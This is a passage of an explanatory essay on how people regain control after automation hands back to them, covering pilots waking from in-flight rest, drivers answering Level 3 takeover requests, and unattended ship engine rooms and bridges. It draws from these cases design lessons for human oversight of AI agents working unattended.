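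Waiting for the captain could also settle a decision before the crew had made it. In the hydraulic scenario, the second system failed when the aircraft was roughly midway between Scotland and Iceland. One pilot, flying alone, continued towards Iceland until the captain could resume work, which took the aircraft further from the British airports. An aircraft in flight loses some of its options during a 15-minute wait, while a paused AI agent might not.

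This put first officers in a difficult position. One said that a diversion was not his decision to make but that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time". Niedermeier and Buch recommend that crews discuss possible diversion airports and their weather in the briefing before the rest period. The lone pilot could then start a diversion that the captain had already agreed to, and the captain could review it on returning.

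### The 15-minute recovery rule

During the recovery period, captains could look at the displays and listen to their colleague's account, but they were not supposed to enter data, make calculations or help decide where to land. Five of the nine captains broke this rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. Two of them were back in their normal role within three minutes of the call.

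The captains had been awake throughout, so they had no sleep inertia to recover from. Their impatience shows how hard it is to watch someone else handle an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how a groggy pilot would behave. Some said the rule felt artificial, especially for the person responsible for the flight. Three proposed letting returning pilots judge for themselves when they were ready.

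Rutten and colleagues reject that idea because pilots who have just woken are poor judges of their own fitness. There are good reasons for a fixed waiting period, but they expect pilots to break it in an emergency, when it matters most. They suggest guidelines that specify what a newly woken pilot may do and decide. Crews might find these easier to follow than a ban on nearly everything.

### What the captains understood when they returned

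The captains rated their own situation awareness surprisingly highly. On a scale with a maximum of 70, their median score for the recovery period was 49.6 in the medical scenario and 46.9 in the hydraulic one. The lone pilots, who had been present throughout, rated themselves lower, at 39.0 and 32.8.

These scores are weak evidence that the captains had caught up. The scale combines how well people think they understand a situation with how demanding it is and how much attention they have to spare. A captain who is only watching can therefore score higher than a pilot who is working hard, even if the captain knows less. In the hydraulic scenario, the captains' median fell to 38.6 after they resumed work. People may also not realize what they have missed. One returning captain first chose Lisbon because he had overlooked an official notice about the airport.

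Most captains said the A350's status pages helped them catch up by listing failures and their consequences. One reported no delay. Others said that when they had not seen or heard the first warning, they could see the current situation but not what the lone pilot had done to reach it. One captain suggested adding a box to the display to summarise events for the returning pilot.

The hydraulic failure suited those pages well, because the aircraft identified it correctly and displayed the consequences. Some pilots thought a vaguer problem would be harder to diagnose. Several named unreliable airspeed, which started the events that led to the crash of Air France 447, though they considered it very unlikely on an A350. The captains in the hydraulic scenario had also been away for only about 15 minutes, and a pilot returning after two hours would have much more to learn.

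The final briefing is supposed to supply the missing history, but crews often did not complete it. Niedermeier and Buch report that six of the nine crews completed it in the medical scenario and only three in the hydraulic one. Some captains and lone pilots shared information during the recovery period instead. The crew that discovered the Lisbon error had started the final briefing but never finished it.

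### An engine fire four minutes after waking

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test in which pilots could sleep during a simulated flight. The ten participants arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer put on a sleeping mask and lay back in the cockpit seat, and the captain flew alone.

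In three crews, air traffic control reported after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, which was an agreed reason to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned 150 minutes and had the same engine fire 40 minutes later. In the interrupted group, the first officers slept for an average of 38 minutes, but this figure comes from two people because one sleep recording failed. Both woke from light sleep about four minutes before the fire.

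| Average time from the fire warning, in minutes | Two crews with a completed rest | Three crews with an interrupted rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the engine back to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Press the fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes for a step that Fischer and colleagues do not consider time-critical.

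However, these times can't show how well the newly woken pilots were thinking, because they measure the whole crew and the captain had been awake throughout. One first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' work and checked his own actions as best he could. That crew still dealt with the fire, and a reader couldn't tell from its time alone that one pilot had taken no part. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the study was too small to analyse the crews' decisions about where to land.

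The conditions were mild in some ways. The sleepers woke from light sleep in the morning, and the airport closure gave them a few minutes to wake up before the fire. After hearing about the closure, one captain also slowed his own work to give his colleague longer to wake up. He later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots into unsafe decisions of that kind.

### The pilot who stays awake

Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and peak sleepiness averaged 8.5 out of 9 for the two who completed the full period. The captains were bored, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One thought that, in an emergency, a tired lone pilot might be a bigger problem than the colleague who had just woken.

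Captains found it harder to stay alert because they did not want to disturb the sleeping pilot. They moved less than they wanted to and contacted the cabin and air traffic control less often. They quickly recognised the airport closure as a reason to end the rest, but were slow to end it. The researchers were ready to prompt any captain who had not called within a minute.

This qualifies the result from the A350 study, where a clear warning brought nine prompt calls. People can still be reluctant to call when a written recall condition makes clear that they should. Rank can't explain the hesitation, because the captains outranked the people they had to wake. But the captains were tired, and unlike in the A350 study, the colleague was really asleep.

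The study may overstate the fatigue, since the captains could not have coffee or food, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake for comparison. Tiredness is also common on ordinary flights. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, in which 76% reported an involuntary moment of sleep on duty in the previous month. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. For most of an eMCO rest, there would be no second pilot to notice such a lapse, as there usually is on today's flights.

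The lone pilot must also stay strapped in and can't go to the toilet. Rutten and colleagues report that healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, less than the planned 150 minutes. A pilot who can't wait might have to leave the controls to someone still recovering from sleep.

### The June 2025 conclusion

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. One reason was sleep inertia, and the others concerned what the second pilot does while awake.

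One of those jobs is to notice when a colleague becomes ill or falls asleep. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to recognise a subtle case. Cameras and other sensors can't yet detect these problems as reliably as a pilot can. Rutten and colleagues also considered having cabin crew look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next visit, five times as long as in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

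The second pilot also checks the first one's work. Software could do this for some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no adequate substitute for the rest. In the Lisbon error, for example, each step in setting the new course could have been correct even though the airport was closed.

Some emergencies may leave too little time to recall the sleeping pilot. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeper would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time. The aircraft could start an emergency descent automatically, but Rutten and colleagues are unsure whether the sleeper could put on the mask in time.

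The conclusion doesn't prove that eMCO would cause more accidents, because the two simulator studies had only 14 crews in total, too few to measure how often rare disasters happen. The researchers also could not judge how much the manufacturers' planned systems would help, because the manufacturers had not supplied details of them. But the manufacturers have to show that eMCO is as safe as current operations, and the evidence did not show that.

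### Manufacturers, unions and the regulator

The main European manufacturers are "confident that the objective in terms of safety is achievable", according to EASA's leaflet on the project, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*. Their case depends on future cockpits having more automation and better pilot monitoring, so a test in today's A350 doesn't refute it.

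Pilots' unions oppose the plan. The European Cockpit Association argues in a 2021 position paper, *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, that the industry wants longer working days from fewer pilots. It warns that lone pilots will tire faster, that nobody will catch their mistakes, and that an aircraft "cannot simply pull over and stop" while a woken colleague recovers from sleep. The association also asks why manufacturers don't install the new technology in cockpits with two pilots, if it works so well. That question is hard to answer on safety grounds alone, though airlines may be less willing to pay for equipment that doesn't reduce their crew costs.

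Both sides have money or jobs at stake, and the dispute affected the research. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project avoided public events because the subject was so sensitive. Fischer and colleagues cite the politics as one possible reason they found only five crews in ten months, although they also offered no payment. Pilots with strong views may have been especially keen to take part or to stay away.

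EASA had considered allowing eMCO as early as 2027. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency postponed its decision by three years in January 2025. After the June report, EASA dropped separate rulemaking for eMCO and made it part of longer-term work on a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Before reconsidering, EASA wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* predicts that these systems will need years of testing with two pilots on board.

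The unions still consider the matter open. *RCO Update* (2025), from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, after developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. Better AI assistance might eventually strengthen the manufacturers' case for smaller crews, but it can also help two pilots who both stay at the controls.

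### An agent with nobody on watch

Under eMCO, a qualified pilot stays awake at the controls, and EASA considered that safeguard insufficient on its own. An AI agent working alone overnight has no equivalent. Some overnight runs may still be acceptable, because EASA compares eMCO with the safety of two-pilot airline flights, and an agent editing a copy of some code doesn't need to meet that standard.

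Designers and users can make software slow to call for help, much as worry about annoying the captain can delay a pilot's call. A developer who gets false alarms on two nights may raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a program's error rate rises, returns to normal and rises again, much as the passenger's condition changed. A rule that requires certainty would delay the call to the developer. A better rule could pause the affected work at the first rise and call the developer if the cause is still unknown after ten minutes.

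The developer also needs the history that the returning captains lacked. A status page might show that a database is running normally but not that the agent restored it from an old copy an hour ago. The record should therefore include both the agent's actions and the information behind each important decision, so that the developer can check the equivalent of the Lisbon airport notice directly.

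## Cars that drive themselves until they ask for the driver

Pilots returning from a rest had minutes to catch up, but a driver usually has seconds. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, grades automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film while the car stays within the conditions it was designed to handle, but must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*. Level 3 allows an absence phase in which the overseer stays in the seat but stops watching the road. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without anyone taking over.

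### The UN rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving such cars. It took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h two years later. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

The manufacturer declares which situations will make the car call the driver back, and an approval authority checks the design, so they judge much of the risk before anyone buys the car. The car checks the remaining conditions each time the driver switches the system on. It must be on a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must be suitable, the system must have no relevant faults, and the driver must be belted in and available. These conditions apply for as long as the car is driving itself, and if any of them stops holding, the car normally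 has to issue a takeover request. A user of Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, can leave at any time.

The car also keeps checking that the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver immediately, and it issues a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a takeover request.

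A request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car's screens stop showing films or games, and the signal must become stronger within 4 seconds. The car keeps driving, but if the driver doesn't respond, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers the same 10 seconds.

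The stop is only a partly safe holding state. The car stops in its own lane, where other drivers have to avoid it, unless it can change lanes by itself and reach the hard shoulder.

Under the regulation, if the driver only takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car keeps control until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also force the handover by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

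### Motorway exits and fallen loads

A car can predict some, but not all, of the times it will leave its envelope. For example, the planned route shows where it will leave the motorway, so the regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if nobody responds.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at the manoeuvre's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres. A car that keeps its speed until it starts braking must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. This is easy to arrange because the exit is known from the start of the journey.

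The car must also ask the driver to take over as soon as its sensors detect a problem such as roadworks, heavy rain, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. For a car approved to drive at 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors with a range of at least 150 metres. The car covers that distance in just over 4 seconds, so it cannot give the driver 10 seconds' warning of debris first detected at that range.

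The car therefore has to handle the debris without the driver. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 130 metres to stop, which leaves roughly half a second to react. The takeover request can bring the driver back to deal with the aftermath, but it can't protect against a collision. Liang excludes such emergencies from her research on time budgets because they require automatic fallbacks.

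Better information can help a car predict some handovers that would otherwise be unexpected. A car that learned of roadworks from its map or from vehicles ahead could warn the driver a kilometre in advance. But if its sensors fail to detect that the lane markings have disappeared, it will not recall the driver when it should. The regulation requires continuous self-checks, but these work only for failures the system can detect.

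### The first touch of the controls

To take over, the driver has to notice the request, look at the road, put their hands on the wheel, work out what is happening and choose a response. After steering or braking, they still need to settle into stable control. These steps overlap, so a driver can be holding the wheel before they understand the scene.

*Takeover time* usually means the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Many experimenters set the threshold for this at turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. The measure therefore ends before the driver has stable control, and it doesn't test what the driver has understood of the situation.

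*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
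|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

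*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust their position before they act. A fast takeover may therefore mean only that the situation was urgent.

The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too optimistic for real owners. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so they often took over repeatedly. An owner who gets a first request after months of driving is probably more like the slower first-time participants. The figure for handheld devices also shows a gap in the UN rule, because the car can switch off its own screen but not the driver's phone.

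*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later analysis of 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with 14.8% shorter times. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, it also reports faster takeovers in heavier traffic. Traffic gives a driver more to check but also more reason to hurry, so its effect may depend on the situation.

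Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers during road tests by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But test drivers are there to supervise the car, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

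### Slow drivers and the time budget

Whether a car crashes depends on how quickly its own driver takes over, so an average can't show that the time budget for taking over is long enough. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on this problem. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but individual studies recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed the comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds.

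In their review, one group of older drivers who were reading when the request came took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times tend to cluster at the fast end with a long tail of slow ones, so the table assumes a lognormal distribution, which has that shape. The last column also requires 4 seconds to spare, the smallest margin that kept collisions to an acceptable rate in one experiment cited in the review.

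| Time budget | Drivers per 1,000 who take over too late | Drivers per 1,000 who are late or have less than 4 s to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 289 | nearly all |
| 7 s | 83 | 757 |
| 10 s | 12 | 158 |
| 15 s | fewer than 1 | 6 |

About one driver in 12 would miss a seven-second deadline, even though the group averages 4.33 seconds. About 12 in 1,000 would take longer than 10 seconds, compared with only 1 in 1,000 if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve with the same average and spread. If a manufacturer's cars issued 100,000 requests a day to drivers like these (an invented figure), about 1,200 would still be unanswered after 10 seconds.

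The real numbers could be higher or lower. These drivers were in no danger and had plenty of time. They would probably have hurried if given less, so the shares of late drivers in the upper rows are probably too high. But Zhang and colleagues point out that studies leave drivers who never respond out of the average, and the time budget most needs to allow for those drivers.

An earlier request gives slow drivers more time, but Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take it for a false alarm if it comes long before anything looks wrong. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin. This could spare quick drivers an early interruption, but a wrong prediction would do most harm to a slow driver mistaken for a fast one. For a motorway exit, a simpler solution is to warn everyone early and say how far away the exit is.

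The UN rule doesn't rely entirely on the prediction being right. A driver who fails to respond within 10 seconds can expect the car to begin coming to a stop. Some cars will therefore stop on motorways because their drivers respond too slowly, which is much better than driving on with nobody in control but can still cause harm.

### Control after the hands are back

Experiments with different warning times show that reaction speed is a poor measure of how well drivers retake control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reviews one in which drivers reacted fastest with a 3-second warning, but their reactions were safest and least demanding with 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also describe drivers who responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

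Gruden and colleagues also measured how long drivers took to settle down after taking over on a simulated city road. The table compares their result with the average takeover time from Zhang and colleagues and with three measures from other experiments that they review.

| Sign of recovery | Time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| First steering or braking | 2.7 s | the request |
| Steering and speed settle | 8 to 10 s | the takeover |
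| Drivers say that they feel stable (three experiments) | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s | the takeover |
| Unsafe driving becomes much less likely | 20 s | the request |
| Lane keeping is still poor in about a quarter of drivers | more than 5 min | the takeover |

The drivers in the last row spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane. Gruden and colleagues also mention drivers in an earlier study who had taken over successfully by the usual definition, even though they did nothing to avoid a collision except press the brake.

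Looking at the road is also an early stage of taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares time windows that start 2 seconds apart. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road changed little after the first window, but their steering kept changing for about 8 seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing in the last window, which began 12 seconds after the takeover. A driver who is looking at the road can therefore pass the attentiveness check in the UN rule several seconds before they are steering normally.

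With the common 7-second budget, a driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds reaches the obstacle 4.3 seconds later, when their steering would usually still be unsteady. Some of that unsteadiness may come from swerving or braking to avoid the obstacle, so the 8 to 10 seconds may include more than the time needed to understand the scene.

Studies that directly measure drivers' awareness of the situation also support longer warnings. Liang and colleagues report that drivers in one experiment had low situation awareness with a 7-second warning. Gruden and colleagues cite an online study of leaving a motorway in which awareness was best with a warning of 16 to 30 seconds. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, identifies 23 factors that affect this awareness, including the driver, the traffic and the task the driver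 was doing. Because these factors vary, no single warning time is likely to suit every case.

### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

The longer the car drives itself, the sleepier the driver tends to become. In *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies, Pan, Logan and colleagues (2025) found that drowsiness also tended to increase with the level of automation. Younger drivers became drowsy more easily, but older drivers performed worse when they took over, steering later and having more collisions.

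Reading or watching something kept drivers more awake, but they braked later and came closer to colliding. Asking drivers to monitor the road improved their takeovers, though it removes the main attraction of Level 3. Voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving helped drivers stay alert and take over faster. Scheduled driving looks especially promising because it also gives drivers practice, which made takeovers about a second faster in the 2019 analysis.

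Sleeping drivers are a harder case. Pan and colleagues identify sleep inertia as a factor in takeover performance. The 1.19-second delay after closing the eyes is a poor measure of that effect, because people with closed eyes may be awake and sleep inertia tends to affect accuracy more than speed. Pilots get 20 minutes to recover from a nap, so a 10-second request can't safely recall a sleeping driver.

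The UN rule tries to prevent this by ending the absence phase when the driver shows no signs of being available. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after blinking and moving their head. Those signs could count as availability for another 30 seconds, the warning could last 15 seconds, and the request to take over must run for at least 10 seconds before the car normally begins to stop. The car might therefore drive for 55 seconds or more while the driver sleeps.

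That is acceptable if the car can handle everything it meets in that time. But drowsy people still blink and move, so the check may detect sleep more reliably than the drowsiness that precedes it. Asking drivers to rate their own sleepiness doesn't solve the problem either. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), which examines scent as an early cue before a takeover, notes that a standard sleepiness scale doesn't directly measure visual attention, situation awareness or readiness to move.

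### Mercedes-Benz drops Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. By November 2026, the company had changed its approach. 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reports that its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the system had limited practical use and that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. The new S-Class launched in January 2026 without Drive Pilot, and Mercedes also removed the system from the revised EQS.

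According to the same report, the system worked at up to 64 km/h on congested stretches of mapped motorway, in daylight and good weather. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* likewise attributes the decision to drop the system from new US cars to the technology being too limited for real conditions.

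Neither report cites failed takeovers as a reason for the decision, so it is weak evidence about whether drivers can take back control safely. It does show that cautious operating limits make the system harder to sell. At 64 km/h a car covers only 178 metres in 10 seconds, so calling the driver back is much easier to manage than at 130 km/h, but few people will pay thousands of euros to look away only in traffic jams. Other manufacturers may judge that trade-off differently.

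Mercedes is now concentrating on Level 2. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a system, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use it far more widely than Drive Pilot, but they must always be ready to take over. They therefore have to keep watching a car that rarely requires intervention, a task that produces a vigilance decrement.

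Mercedes is testing Level 4 robotaxis, which don't rely on a driver, in Abu Dhabi. Burzer expects Level 4 production cars only after 2030. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The view through the windscreen

A driver who looks up can see most of what matters, including the road, the lane markings and the nearest cars, and rarely needs to know what the car was doing five minutes earlier. A developer returning to an AI agent often does need that history, so an agent's overseer will likely need far longer than even the slower recovery times from driving.

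The gap between a driver touching the controls and regaining stable control is a more useful comparison for AI oversight. A company might report that its developers acknowledge an agent's alerts within 30 seconds on average. Like takeover time, that figure shows that someone has responded, but not whether they understand the problem. The company could get a better measure by planting a harmless fault in the agent's work, calling the developer back and timing how long they take to identify it. It should then plan for the slowest developers in the test, including any who never find the fault.

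Designers of agent software could also copy two parts of the UN rule. The software could check that the developer is reachable before an agent starts work that may need a decision, and pause the agent if the developer doesn't answer a later check. It could also keep the approval button locked until the developer has opened the relevant changes. Like the car's gaze check, this would show only that the developer had looked, so for a risky change the software could also ask the developer to state what the change will delete or overwrite.

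## Ships with unattended engine rooms and the proposal for an unattended bridge

Since the 1960s, many cargo ships have run at night with nobody in the engine room, an arrangement known as an *unattended machinery space*, or E0. This is now routine, and the engineer can go to bed, whereas a driver who may have ten seconds to respond has to stay in the seat. In 2018, two employees of the technology company ABB proposed something similar for the bridge, where an officer navigates and looks out for other ships, but leaving the bridge unattended is still experimental.

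### A night without anyone in the engine room

On a ship with an unattended engine room, the engineers work by day and take turns on duty at night. Before leaving in the evening, the duty engineer walks round the engine room, looks for leaks, checks temperatures, pressures and tank levels, and deals with anything likely to set off an alarm before morning. The engineer then switches the alarms through to their cabin and tells the officer on the bridge that the engine room is empty. The engineer may sleep but must be ready to come down at once.

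The engineer therefore judges the risk each evening, but only on a ship whose equipment has met fixed requirements, most of which come from SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. Someone also has to keep checking that the equipment works. Under the US Coast Guard's *MSP Process for Requesting Minimally Attended or Periodically Unattended (MAMS/PUMS) Endorsements*, for example, an applicant submits procedures for periodic safety tests, and a Coast Guard inspector may repeat some of them on board.

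Most of the recall conditions are set limits on temperatures, pressures and levels. A sensor reading outside its limit sounds an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin, and also on the bridge if the officer there needs to know. If nobody attends to the alarm within a set time, the system calls the other engineers. An engineer who goes down alone at night has to reset a separate timer at least every 30 minutes, so that colleagues will find out if the engineer is hurt.

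Some faults need a response before a person can reach the engine room. Backup pumps start automatically, and a safety system shuts down any machinery in immediate danger. But under SOLAS, the safety system may stop the engine that drives the ship only if continued running could lead to serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion.

Engineers go back to a continuous watch in narrow channels, near ports and often in bad weather, even if the machinery is working properly. The time they have to respond to a fault depends on the ship's position as well as on the fault. A ship that loses power in a channel can run aground within minutes, but in mid-ocean it can usually drift for hours.

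### Silenced alarms and badly timed shutdowns

An alarm can't call anyone back if it is silenced or switched off. In February 2015, the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland. The officer alone on the bridge had been drinking. Nobody had switched on the alarm that alerts the rest of the crew when a watchkeeper stops responding, and someone had silenced the alarm that warns when the ship leaves its planned track. An engineer asleep in a cabin depends on alarms even more than an officer on watch does. Testing the alarms before leaving shows only that they work at that moment, so the system should also call someone if anyone later silences an alarm or switches it off.

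Automatic shutdown can be a safe holding state for one part of a system but dangerous for the whole. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was close to the Norwegian coast in a gale when its generators, which were short of oil, shut down automatically and the ship lost power. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting. It came within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restored some power, roughly half an hour after losing it. Stopping an engine that is short of oil protects the engine and usually does the ship little harm, but here it endangered everyone on board.

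### The B0 proposal

International watchkeeping rules forbid the officer on watch to leave the bridge unattended. *Learning to Swim* contrasts the bridge, which someone must staff at all times, with engine rooms, which can already run without crew. The collision regulations also require a proper lookout by sight and hearing. Circulars from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, banned even trials with a single watchkeeper at night, and the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping asked the IMO to withdraw them, according to Air Freight News' *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC/Circ.733* (2024).

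In *B0*, Lehtovaara and Tervo propose having no watchkeeper on the bridge for part of an ocean crossing. The name continues an informal scale on which B2 means an officer and a lookout, and B1 means an officer alone. Before leaving the bridge, the officer would test the navigation equipment and alarms, confirm that the conditions below hold, and record all this in the ship's log.

| Subject | Proposed condition for leaving the bridge |
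|---|---|
| Sea ahead | No land, shallow water or traffic within 96 nautical miles, up to 45° either side of the course |
| Sea all around | Nothing within 10 nautical miles |
| Other ships | None in sight, and none due to make its closest approach within 2 hours or to pass within 1 nautical mile |
| Weather | Good visibility, low waves and no ice |
| Engine room | Fit to run unattended |
| Equipment | Navigation, backup and monitoring equipment all working |
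| Longest absence | 5 h 24 min at 15 knots, or 8 h 36 min at 10 knots |

If any of these conditions is no longer met, an alarm calls the officer, and then the captain if the officer doesn't respond. An engine-room alarm serious enough to bring back an engineer always brings the officer back to the bridge too. The system uses cameras to detect land and other ships, and microphones to detect sound signals. The officer also receives recordings of radio messages and must confirm within a set time that they have heard them. Every measurement must come from at least two independent sources.

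The proposal gives the officer an hour to respond, with up to 15 minutes to reach the bridge and 45 to get used to the dark and assess the situation. This allows generous time for context recovery, much longer than the 20 minutes that European guidance gives a pilot after a nap.

The 96 miles are harder to defend. That is the longest range on many radar displays, but radar detects little beyond the horizon. A common rule of thumb gives its range in nautical miles as 2.2 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights in metres of the antenna and the target. With an antenna 40 metres up and another ship 25 metres tall, that is about 25 miles, so an empty screen doesn't show that the next 96 miles are clear.

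The limit on the officer's absence also allows for the ship's own speed but not for the speed of other ships. Lehtovaara and Tervo calculate that two ships 96 miles apart, each sailing at 15 knots, can meet after 3 hours and 12 minutes. An officer away for the full 5 hours and 24 minutes would still be absent when they met, unless an alarm had sounded first. Only the alarms protect against an oncoming ship, because the time limit is designed around land and other fixed hazards.

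### Who would benefit

Lehtovaara and Tervo worked in ABB's marine business, one as head of regulatory affairs. ABB was already installing camera systems that classify nearby objects, and it would gain if regulators accepted such equipment in place of a lookout. That is a reason to check the claimed benefits carefully, but not to dismiss them.

They argue that an officer who spends a whole shift looking at an empty sea becomes tired and less alert. Under B0 the officer could rest or do other work, keep something closer to office hours, and reach busy coastal waters in better condition. The evidence on vigilance and naps makes this plausible. But if shipowners use the free hours to sail with fewer officers, those who remain may be no better rested. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* mentions fewer labour hours as a second purpose of a similar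 project.

Lehtovaara and Tervo also believe, without offering evidence, that an alarm would make the bridge team more alert than a danger they watch build up slowly. An alarm may well sharpen the attention of someone doing paperwork, but a sleeping officer would wake with sleep inertia, and neither person would have seen the build-up that helps to explain the danger.

Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues (2026), in *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges*, tested the idea in a bridge simulator. Eight experienced navigators went through four scenarios, covering both B0 and a continuously staffed bridge. Their performance, workload and situation awareness were broadly similar in both, and they may have been slightly better at anticipating events under B0. In interviews, the navigators worried about whether they would detect failures and how quickly they could re-engage after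 an alarm. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a serious difference, and it can't show how often a rare failure would lead to a collision.

### Calling the crew before the ship needs them

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, offer a more exact test of when a crew may leave the controls. It compares two times. The *maximum response time*, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest the crew will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The *response deadline*, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without them. The crew may be away only if

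*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

This resembles the time-budget inequality but requires more of the system, which has to forecast that it will leave its operating envelope and call the crew at least *T*<sub>MR</sub> before it does. The time budget, by contrast, starts when trouble becomes detectable. If the system can keep control for a while but can't calculate for how long, Rødseth and colleagues would have the operator stay nearby and judge how long it is safe to be away.

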